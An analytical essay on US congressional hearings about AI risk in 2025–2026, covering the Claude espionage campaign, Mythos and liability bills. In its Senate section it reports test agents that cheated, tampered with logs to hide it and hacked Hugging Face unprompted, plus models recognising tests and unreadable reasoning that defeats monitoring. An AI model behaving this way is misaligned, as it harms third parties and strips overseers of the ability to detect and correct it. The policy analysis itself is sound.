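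Burlison next compared AI to a tractor that makes each farmer more productive, and concluded that AI would always need a person at the centre. The comparison fits the AI tools of 2025 better than it fits the machine Good described, which would outdo people at every intellectual task.

More of the hearing was about jobs than about AI self-improvement. Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, said AI would create more jobs than it displaced. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia replied that he was seeing companies lay off 40 people in an IT department and replace them with AI and about five people. Eli Crane of Arizona doubted that retraining would help workers whose education had lost its value. Both members raised a sensible objection to a reassuring answer, though Subramanyam's numbers were anecdotal.

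Hammond had also given the members a way to measure progress. He cited METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, judged by the time it takes a person. OpenAI's GPT-5, released the month before, had reached 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the figure was doubling every four to seven months:

137 minutes × 2 × 2 = 548 minutes, or about 9 hours

On that trend, agents would manage a full working day's task within 8 to 14 months, or between May and November 2026. Hammond left out the important qualification that GPT-5 succeeded only about half the time on tasks of that length. No member asked about the figures. The forecast held up well. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

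### The espionage hearing of December 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. The House Homeland Security Committee asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, appeared instead at a joint subcommittee hearing on 17 December.

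Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma, one of the two chairs, admitted that many members felt "really unqualified to be in these discussions". He then gave a mostly accurate account of the campaign. He said it proved that AI could run complex attacks at speeds no human could match, and that attackers would find other models if American companies improved their safeguards.

He overstated how autonomous such attacks were when he said they needed "little to no human interaction". Graham estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's official transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also invented some results, which the hackers had to check, and most of the attempted break-ins failed.

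The remaining human work still matters, because it limits how many attacks a group can run. If every task takes equal effort:

work per person, compared with no AI = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)

At 80% automation, one person can do the work of five, and at 90% the work of ten. Full automation would remove the limit on how much work one person can do. Graham estimated that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager.

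Shri Thanedar of Michigan understood another consequence, saying in his opening statement that AI made attacks easier for poorer countries and criminal groups. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, later made a similar point when he told the subcommittees that AI was reducing the time, cost and skill an attack required.

Thanedar spent more of his statement attacking President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Graham also wanted to limit China's access to chips, so that it could not train models better at hacking than America's. But the hackers in this case used an American model on American computers, so chip controls would not have stopped them. Anthropic caught them by noticing how they were using Claude.

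The witnesses cited recent results. Graham wrote in testimony that models could not complete most basic security tasks two years earlier, but had begun to beat people in some competitions in 2025. Coates described newly released research in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional security testers on a live network.

Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the other chair, said of the subject, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed," according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

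### Kratsios and "hypothetical harms", January 2026

On 14 January 2026, a House Science subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, about the administration's AI plan. The transcript in *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026) includes 22 members. Most asked about education, research budgets, state laws or Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, and only two raised superintelligence.

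George Whitesides of California asked how Kratsios saw the risk of recursive self-improvement, and said it would probably be irresponsible to have no plan for it. Kratsios said the government should fund research on the problem, but that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good. He treated the question as if it were only about regulation, and did not say whether the administration had a plan. Whitesides understood the risk but did not press him for an answer. He replied "We'll see," said the future of the human race was at stake, and used his last minute to criticise cuts to science.

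Don Beyer of Virginia, the last to speak, answered Kratsios better. He pointed out that what was theoretical now could soon be real, and that even the best computer scientists did not know exactly how neural networks worked. This was correct and relevant, because it is hard to wait for proof of a danger when nobody can inspect a system and predict what it will do. But Beyer also moved on to another subject, the president's order against state AI laws.

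Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist who has designed chips, asked the most technical follow-up. He asked how the government would stop China from using Nvidia's H200 chips for weapons research. Kratsios said that officials could identify the end users from export licence applications. Foster asked whether officials would also know what each user was running on the chips, since a customer could claim to be developing drugs while developing nerve agents. Kratsios replied that America's adversaries already had chips that could do such work.

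Rich McCormick of Georgia was less accurate on the same subject. He was glad that the administration had "taken off the restrictions" on selling chips to China. Kratsios told him that China still could not buy the most advanced chips and that the administration had capped H200 exports at half the volume sold to American customers.

Sheri Biggs of South Carolina correctly explained the appeal of open-weight models. She described closed models as ones whose training was secret, which was slightly wrong because companies can publish a model's weights and still keep its training data secret. The mistake did not affect her question about how America could compete with the growing number of Chinese open-weight models.

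Kratsios told Sarah McBride of Delaware that there was too much emphasis on testing "a small handful of frontier models", since most businesses would use smaller models adapted to their needs. McBride, who was promoting standard safety documents for AI models, did not dispute this. Less than five months later, the president ordered officials to develop tests of frontier models' hacking abilities.

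### The roundtable of 16 April 2026

In April many members were thinking about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had limited to selected customers because it appeared able to break into well-defended systems. Members of a House Oversight subcommittee discussed it with company executives, academics and policy experts at a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power."

Newsday reported a wide range of fears among members. James Walkinshaw of Virginia worried that federal employees might be giving sensitive government data to chatbots. William Timmons of South Carolina asked about AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. Dave Min of California feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on people's lives. Maxwell Frost of Florida said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible rules, and imagined the house on fire ten years later.

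McGuire worried that an AI might refuse to let American forces use lethal force because it judged doing so immoral. This could happen, and it is a form of the control problem, although he feared too much moral restraint in an AI rather than too little. In September he had asked mainly about China, energy and hiring.

Crane asked the panel whether anyone believed that the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill people, but wanted the government to fund safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". Crane's question shows that he took the most serious risk seriously, but it does not show that he understood how people could lose control of AI, because he named no way AI might cause destruction.

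Burlison was more cheerful. He compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

### Frontier models and critical infrastructure, June 2026

On 2 June the president signed an order setting up classified tests of AI's hacking abilities and a voluntary system for giving the government early access to frontier models. Ogles's Homeland Security subcommittee met two days later. Only four members speak in the unofficial transcript published in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). The official record lists all four as present at the December hearing too.

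Ogles correctly said that models could now find and exploit unknown software flaws on their own. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), he called this "a powerful defensive advantage" in the right hands and a weapon in the wrong ones.

Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island asked what would have happened if Anthropic had simply released Mythos, or sold it to Vladimir Putin. He recognized that the new early-access system was still voluntary and asked whether it should be compulsory. Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, supported the voluntary approach and wanted defenders to have wide access. Magaziner then asked what would stop a less responsible company from selling to the highest bidder. Cable said that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind, so attackers already had similar tools.

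Magaziner noticed that this did not answer his question and kept arguing for some form of vetting. But he did not address Cable's point, which limits what vetting can achieve. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, estimated the gap between American and foreign models at about four to six months. On that estimate, a 30-day government check before release would give defenders roughly five to seven months before similar abilities appeared elsewhere.

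Even that may not be long enough. Cable said that developers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 flaws Anthropic had disclosed using Mythos:

1,500 × 0.06 = 90 fixed, leaving 1,410

Vince Fong of California recognized that rural hospitals and small water districts might receive the same list of flaws as a large company but lack the staff to deal with it. He asked how to keep them from falling behind. In January, he had asked Kratsios about AI education.

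Delia Ramirez of Illinois asked who would be legally responsible if an AI agent protecting a city's water system made a bad decision and shut it down. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, didn't know. She also asked what recourse the community would have, and he wasn't sure. Her questions required no technical detail, but they depended on an agent being able to act, rather than only advise as a chatbot does.

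Sandra Joyce of Google warned the subcommittee against focusing only on the newest models, because criminals without access to them had already used AI to write an attack on a previously unknown flaw. Ogles later followed up by asking about the altered chatbots that criminals could buy. Joyce said that some cost as little as $99 a month, though some advertisements were scams.

Magaziner said that no witness before the subcommittee, and no member of either party, had supported selling advanced chips to China. If he meant the whole House, he was wrong, because McCormick had praised the sales in January.

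All four members treated AI mainly as a tool people would use to attack, defend or spy. The possibility of a model attacking other systems without instructions came up only when Ogles mentioned Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. That danger was behind the September Senate hearing on the Hugging Face incident.

### Which results members knew about

| Session | Recent evidence | What members did with it |
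|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5's performance on tasks of about two hours | Nobody asked about it, though Burlison cited AlphaEvolve |
| December 2025 | The espionage campaign using Claude | The committee called the hearing because of it |
| January 2026 | The same campaign, made public two months earlier | Nobody mentioned it, though two chairmen referred to AI-enabled cyberattacks |
| April 2026 | Mythos | Many members raised it |
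| June 2026 | Mythos and the attack tool made by criminals | Three of the four discussed Mythos, and Ogles followed up on the criminals |

Members learned about dramatic events within weeks but paid less attention to measurements. The January hearing shows that news of even a dramatic event did not always reach another committee. A member could have cited the espionage campaign to show Kratsios that some harms from AI were no longer hypothetical, although it involved misuse rather than self-improvement.

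Meserole told the June hearing that Mythos should not have surprised anyone, because its abilities matched forecasts made more than a year earlier. He said ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the latest models had each caught policymakers off guard, though experts had expected all three. His organisation represents the companies that make frontier models and has an interest in portraying their progress as orderly. But Congress had already received some of the warnings he wanted it to hear. House Oversight Committee members heard Hammond's forecast in September, and Graham described a similar trend in December.

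### What the roundtable format added

Crane, Burlison and McGuire attended both the September hearing and the April roundtable. Crane talked about jobs and Taiwan in September and the possibility of destruction in April, when McGuire also raised a new concern about military AI. Burlison, who had quoted Good in September on machines that improve themselves, talked in April about factories and local investment. The roundtable's looser format may have brought out hidden beliefs from Crane and McGuire, but not from Burlison.

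News about Mythos may explain the change better than the format does. The public did not know about Mythos in September, and in April it gave members a concrete reason to be afraid. Mace, Whitesides and Beyer had also raised extreme risks in ordinary five-minute rounds. The newspaper report may also make the roundtable sound more anxious than it was.

The format probably made it easier to ask the whole panel an open question, because in a five-minute round the answers to Crane's question could have used up all his time. Members also spoke bluntly about Congress itself, although Brecheen had done so at a hearing. The newspaper account does not include Crane's response to the answers, so it is better evidence of what he feared than of what he understood.

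Extra time at a hearing can have a similar effect. Mace allowed a second round in September and used her turn to ask Hammond how smugglers got chips into China and whether the authorities were stopping the intermediaries. Burlison asked how anyone could give AI values when people could not agree on their own values. Hammond called this an unsolved problem, particularly for systems that act autonomously. Only four members asked questions in June, so each had at least two turns, and Ogles used one of his to ask the witnesses what Congress had got wrong.

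## The September 2026 Senate hearing on AI agents that hacked other systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, without being told to. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, investigated the break-in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

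Those 700 were only 7% of the agents launched, but when a company runs 10,000 agents at once, a small share of them can carry out a large attack.

Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. He called the break-in an "offshoot" of that larger effort. Because training rewards whatever scores well, an agent can learn to cheat, and even attack another company, without being told to.

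Anthropic had a similar problem when its agents reportedly got into the systems of three companies during security tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### The letters of August and September

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell raised the break-in at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and telecommunications, and said the federal government should lead the testing of frontier models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to remain able to shut down, slow or suspend their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Moran had asked about automated AI research at the June 2025 House hearing. On 3 August, a House cybersecurity panel asked Sam Altman for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing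 on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*, 2026).

A week later, Representative Greg Casar's office sent the request for public hearings with AI chief executives, along with letters to two of the companies. Twenty-nine House Democrats signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. The two letters contained 23 numbered questions and gave the companies until 24 August to answer (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). The members asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents and whether any had evaded its safety controls. They asked Anthropic what protections it had added since its own incidents.

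They also asked whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. This was one of the best technical questions any members asked in these years. Whoever wrote it understood that shutting down one agent may not be enough. A model does not normally remember one session in the next, but an agent that can write files can leave notes for a later agent to read, and its text could also end up in a later model's training data. The question is weak evidence of what the members who signed the letter understood, since staff largely write letters like this.

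The signatories belonged to the minority party, so they could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley was in a stronger position because he chairs a subcommittee. In a letter dated 9 September, he told Altman that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the break-in, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. He demanded internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind the company's decisions.

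*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Hawley also accused OpenAI of giving outside auditors too little information. Hawley quoted warnings from Anthropic researchers, one of whom had just resigned, that AI might kill everyone, then asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" In response, OpenAI told reporters that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

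Hawley held his hearing on 30 September, a day before the deadline he had set for the documents.

Other members wanted more than an inquiry. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill, sponsored in the House by Casar, to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026)). Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with three speakers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

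### Hawley on who should pay

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's official page for the hearing, *Rogue AI* (2026), gives the full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The other witnesses were Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial computer systems; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's agreement not to criticise it. Press reports are the main written record of the questioning. They omit some exchanges, so a warning that seems to have gone unanswered may have been answered.

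Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The day before the hearing, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

Hawley answered his own question about liability with "if you break it, you pay for it". He said AI agents were products, so a company that built one recklessly should be responsible if the agent crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. This argument applied an established legal idea soundly and built on the product liability argument he and Richard Blumenthal had made about chatbots.

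He was also sceptical of the executives' request for regulation. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he objected to companies seeking an exemption from antitrust law while denying responsibility for their products. He had good reason to be suspicious, because companies could use an exemption to protect themselves from competition. But rival companies that agree to slow down together may need one, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Without an exemption, the government would probably have to impose any slowdown itself.

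### Why intent is hard to prove

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally requires prosecutors to prove that a person accused of breaking into a computer intended to get in without permission. That requirement fits human hackers but is harder to apply to the Hugging Face case. The engineers who started the test intended to measure the agents' abilities, and a company's intent usually has to come from the people who work for it. The agents did break in, but a court cannot convict them because an AI agent is not a legal person.

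Ohm told the senators that criminal laws written for people could therefore fall short. He thought victims could already use other laws, including state negligence and product liability law and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. These laws require different kinds of proof:

| Standard | What someone has to prove | The difficulty with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A person meant to cause the break-in | Often nobody asked for it |
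| Recklessness | The company knew of a serious risk and ignored it | The proof is mostly in the company's own records |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | Courts have not settled what reasonable care means when testing agents |
| Strict liability | The agent caused a kind of harm that the law covers | The victim still has to trace the harm to the agent |

Ohm asked Congress to think about imposing strict liability if an agent injures or kills someone, or damages critical infrastructure. Strict liability, which courts have long applied to activities such as blasting with explosives, makes someone pay for harm even if they were careful. A victim would not have to prove what anyone at the company was thinking or that its precautions were inadequate.

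Ohm's version would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody. For cases like that, he suggested amending the hacking law so that victims could sue an agent's developers and users for their losses.

Strict liability also changes what a company gains from being careful:

expected cost = chance of harm × size of harm × chance that victims trace it and collect

In a hypothetical example, a company could spend $3 million on better containment and cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. If victims always collect, the company's expected liability falls by $4 million, so the containment is worth buying. If they collect only half the time, it falls by $2 million, which is less than the containment costs, and the company may decide not to buy it. Agents that tamper with logs make the second case more likely.

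Hawley's bill is closer to negligence than to the strict liability his slogan describes. He and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act to amend the hacking law. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. A company that took reasonable precautions could therefore avoid paying for damage its agent caused. The bill is tougher than the slogan in that it includes criminal penalties, and Murphy said executives could go to prison.

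### Why Kokotajlo thought liability was not enough

Liability applies after someone has discovered the harm and a court can make the company pay. Kokotajlo doubted that people would discover it in time. In his spoken statement, later published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that agents had known they were going beyond their assigned tasks and had gone ahead anyway. He feared that if the same thing happened in a year or two with far more capable systems, "we may not notice until it is too late."

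The prepared statement does not discuss liability directly. According to a viewer who commented under it, he argued at the hearing that liability was necessary but insufficient, because companies have a strong financial incentive to reach AGI first and penalties arrive long after the harm. A company also cannot pay more than it is worth, so a disaster that does ten times that much damage costs the company's owners no more than one that bankrupts it.

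Kokotajlo wanted the government to act earlier. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their compute for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to perhaps 10%. That would free about 40% of each company's compute for safety work and customers. He also asked for much more transparency. METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents and had six days at OpenAI's offices. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

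### Incidents nobody reports

The ranking member, Andy Kim of New Jersey, identified a problem that affects every other remedy when he said policymakers did not know how many incidents AI agents had caused, because companies might never make many of them public. A victim cannot sue over a break-in it has not noticed, and a regulator cannot judge whether testing has become safer by counting only the incidents that companies choose to disclose. Kim understood the problem, and it grew more obvious over the following weeks. By December, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) described a series of hacks by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others.

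Ashley Moody of Florida asked the witnesses about ways to share information and report incidents. She also raised fraud and harm to children. Her questions on reporting were relevant, but the brief press account does not show how far she followed up.

A duty to report would solve only part of the problem, because companies can't report what they don't detect. The OpenAI agents had tried to hide what they did, so a useful law would also need to cover what records companies keep and who can inspect them. Kim said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments, which might prove to be "empty declarations".

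Gaudette told senators that many small and midsize utilities lack the staff, money or tools to monitor their own networks. He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system steered the attacker towards the utility's industrial controls and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Since a human attacker was using the AI, existing criminal law could deal with intent in the usual way. The same law fitted the Hugging Face agents badly because no human attacker was using them.

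### Whether caution means losing to China

The discussion of automated AI research turned into an argument about China, much like the House debate on racing and control in June 2025. Gary Peters of Michigan said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because the United States could fall behind if it slowed down and China did not. Joni Ernst of Iowa was more certain that China would keep going. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said, though she also wanted stronger safeguards. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that America had to stay competitive.

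Peters had described a real trade-off and made his conclusion depend on what China did, while Ernst and Scott treated China's behaviour as settled. Their argument is strongest against measures meant to slow companies down, such as Kokotajlo's limit on research computing. It does not count against companies reporting break-ins or containing their test agents better. Scott's point was also not closely related to the subject of the hearing, since the agents in the Hugging Face case belonged to an American company.

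Ruben Gallego of Arizona challenged Ernst's claim about China, asking whether a government that severely restricts the internet and social media was "just going to allow AI rogue agents to go crazy". China's leaders do have reasons to fear software they cannot control, but a government can censor what citizens read without slowing research in a company's laboratory. Gallego showed that Ernst's claim needed evidence, but not that China would agree to slow down.

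Kokotajlo also argued, in reply to Peters, that slowing American companies could slow China's progress too. One possible reason is that Chinese developers would gain less from distilling American models if those models improved more slowly. Slowing American companies would do little to slow a Chinese company that made its own discoveries.

### Gallego on reasoning people cannot read

Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly understand. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He meant it had already happened. A year earlier, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully follow. The Taiwanese report misread the answer as a forecast that models might develop such a language within 12 months.

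This matters because reading a model's intermediate steps is one of the main ways to catch it planning something it should not do. Training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep those steps in plain English. If odd words or abbreviations help the model get the answer, training can make them more common, and the steps gradually become harder to read.

Hobbhahn was then asked how anyone could monitor such systems, and he said researchers had no reliable solution. He said they could train another model to translate the reasoning, but called that "very brittle". People who cannot read the original reasoning would also have no way to check whether the translation was accurate.

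This was the best technical exchange reported from the hearing. Gallego asked a precise question about a danger that most members had never mentioned, and the exchange went on to cover its consequences for regulation. He also raised the lack of a universal kill switch. The two problems are connected, because people who cannot follow what an agent is doing may not know when to use a kill switch.

### Blumenthal on mandatory testing

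Blumenthal urged senators to support the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the job market. The bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in the programme and supplied the requested information, but it sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before deployment.

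Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), researchers at Hobbhahn's organisation, list it among several recent measures that address loss of control. Combining that danger with economic ones creates a difficulty, because an engineer can test whether a model will try to copy itself, but testing a model on its own cannot show how it will affect the job market.

A rule about release would also not cover much of what had gone wrong in July, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. Hobbhahn proposed "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers would have the same access as employees and could test models throughout development. That would cover the period before release and give outsiders more time than the six days METR had received.

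Even good access may not be enough, because models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Kokotajlo told the senators that a model's behaviour in tests would soon provide almost no evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. He said the agents in the July incident had reportedly received some safety training and had reasonable-looking scores on safety tests.

Suppose, in an invented example, that there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that safe models always pass the test:

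chance of danger after a pass = 0.1d / (0.1d + 0.9)

If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing the test, a pass reduces the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If dangerous models recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass reduces it only to about 9.5%. Requiring the test by law would not make it more informative. Mandatory testing could still be useful, because a failure would be a clear warning and testers could look for signs that a model was behaving differently under observation. Whether dangerous models could recognise the test and pass it was the most important question to ask about Blumenthal's proposal, but press accounts do not report any senator asking it.

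### Which warnings the senators took up

The table compares the witnesses' main warnings with the senators' reported responses.

| Warning | Witness | Reported response from senators |
|---|---|---|
| The law has gaps when no person intended a hack | Ohm | Hawley made liability his main subject |
| People can no longer fully read some models' reasoning | Hobbhahn | Gallego drew this out with his questions |
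| AI may soon automate AI research | Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn | Peters and Ernst discussed the danger of falling behind China |
| Outside investigators had too little access | Kokotajlo | Hawley had raised this in his letter, but no question is reported |
| Models recognise tests | Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo | No question is reported |
| Companies should spend less compute on AI research | Kokotajlo | No question is reported |

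Senators had the most trouble with automated AI research. Kokotajlo said AI already wrote almost all the code at the leading companies, and he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Hobbhahn thought it could come within two years. Kokotajlo said people at these companies would go from managing AI workers to something like sitting on the board of a company staffed entirely by AI. They would depend on explanations written by the systems they were supposed to supervise. The groups of agents could also be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

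The reported replies from Peters and Ernst were about whether America could risk slowing down. That is a fair policy question, but the replies did not address whether anyone could still supervise the research if America did not slow down. Gallego came closest to asking about that.

### The December hearing and the bills

On 2 December two House Oversight subcommittees returned to the subject at a hearing called "Defend, Detect, Disclose" (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). Eric Burlison of Missouri wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate" before Congress wrote new ones. He pointed out that there were already laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Ohm had identified one possible gap two months earlier, when he told the Senate that the law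 on unauthorised access may not apply when nobody intended the access.

Burlison also worried that a regulation could take two or three years to develop, and that the technology would have changed by then. This is a good objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to liability or incident reporting, which can stay the same when the models change.

Maxwell Frost of Florida argued that companies could not call their models too strong or unpredictable to control if they left gaps in their own systems. One witness, Neil Chilson of the non-profit Abundance Institute, made a similar point. He said incidents like the Hugging Face break-in "trace back to human decisions", since people had designed the test environments, set the objectives and supervised the runs. But Chilson wanted to use existing law to hold companies to a standard of reasonable care, while Democrats wanted new requirements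 and promised investigations from January.

Both men were right that an agent's independence does not excuse the company running it. The argument is weaker for harms that careful people could not have foreseen, which is where the choice between negligence and strict liability matters most.

Members had several bills to choose from by then:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement | Latest reported step |
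|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Federal testing before release | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | The ability to shut down or limit models | Introduced in summer 2026 |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | A pause until a regulator sets safety rules | Announced in September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley and Murphy | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
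| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Published safety plans and disclosure of automated AI research | Outlined in November 2026 |

Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill two weeks before the September hearing. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported the introduction of the Hawley-Murphy bill the day after the hearing. Neither chamber appears to have passed any of the five bills by early December. Separately, a House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

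Only the SAFE AI Act, of the five, has reported terms that would make companies disclose how they use AI to do AI research. One of its sponsors, Don Beyer of Virginia, told President Trump's science adviser in January that theoretical risks could soon become real. The next hearing on the subject was due on 10 December, when a House Homeland Security subcommittee planned to ask whether the country was ready for a major AI incident (House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When*).

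## Why some members understood more than others

Eric Burlison, who asked in December 2026 where existing laws fell short, used to write software. Four other members with technical training also took leading roles in Congress's work on AI: Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu, Bill Foster and Don Beyer. But some of the best questions came from members without that training. Neal Dunn, who asked whether a model's behaviour could change after six months, is a surgeon, and Nathaniel Moran, who raised automated AI research, is a lawyer.

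### Five members with technical training

Obernolte, a California Republican, describes himself on his office's *Technology* page as a computer engineer and video game developer with a graduate degree in AI. He is the only member of Congress with such a degree, according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025). He earned it in the 1990s, long before language models. In 2024 he chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, which met 25 times and made 85 recommendations.

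Obernolte's technical knowledge shows in the Great American AI Act, the draft bill he released with Lori Trahan of Massachusetts in June 2026. For three years, it would override state laws on developing AI models but not those on using them. The distinction is sound because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rules on training affect the whole country, while a rule on how hospitals use the model can apply only in that state. The ten-year moratorium of 2025 did not make this distinction. Obernolte said in *PROS & CONS of AI Regulation and Innovation* that, as the task force's chairman, he felt obliged to speak up about it.

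Lieu disputes the three years. In Rep. Lieu's office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026), he praises the draft but calls it "a little dangerous" to set a ceiling on state rules instead of a floor. The trend that Samuel Hammond described to House members in September 2025, with the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubling every four to seven months, supports his objection:

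slower case: 2^(36 ÷ 7) ≈ 35 times longer after three years

faster case: 2^(36 ÷ 4) = 512 times longer after three years

Congress could amend the law sooner, but it had passed none of the main AI safety bills by December 2026.

Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree from Stanford, co-chaired the task force. In January 2023 he introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written. After the Hugging Face break-in, his office posted an article with a good explanation of the failure. OpenAI had put its agents in a "sandbox", a container meant to keep them in, but it was never completely sealed because OpenAI had left them a limited internet connection for downloading software tools.

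Lieu's remedy, the AI Kill Switch Act, is more doubtful. Critics considered such proposals more political theatre than workable policy, according to an October 2026 report on his office's *Artificial Intelligence* news page. According to the article on the break-in, OpenAI's models operated on the internet unchecked for four days. A switch does not help until somebody decides to use it, and it cannot stop a copy of a model running on someone else's computers. It could still limit the damage once a company acts. Lieu was pressing for a vote before the end of the year.

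Foster, an Illinois Democrat, worked as a particle physicist at Fermilab, a government laboratory near Chicago. In January 2026 he asked whether officials would know what Chinese customers were running on Nvidia's chips, having noticed that a licence identifies the buyer but doesn't show what the chips are used to compute.

In May 2025 he announced plans for a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill would not close that gap, because tracking a chip's location would not reveal what it is computing. Nvidia argued that a built-in off switch would give hackers a target, which is a more serious objection to disabling chips than to locating them.

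Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and former car dealer, began a master's degree in machine learning at 72. He told President Trump's science adviser that even the best computer scientists did not know exactly how neural networks worked. His AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 would have made developers disclose information about their training data, which would have helped authors as well as researchers looking for bias. But because nobody knows exactly how neural networks work, nobody can predict a model's behaviour from a list of its training data. His SAFE AI Act of 2026 goes further by covering safety plans and automated AI research.

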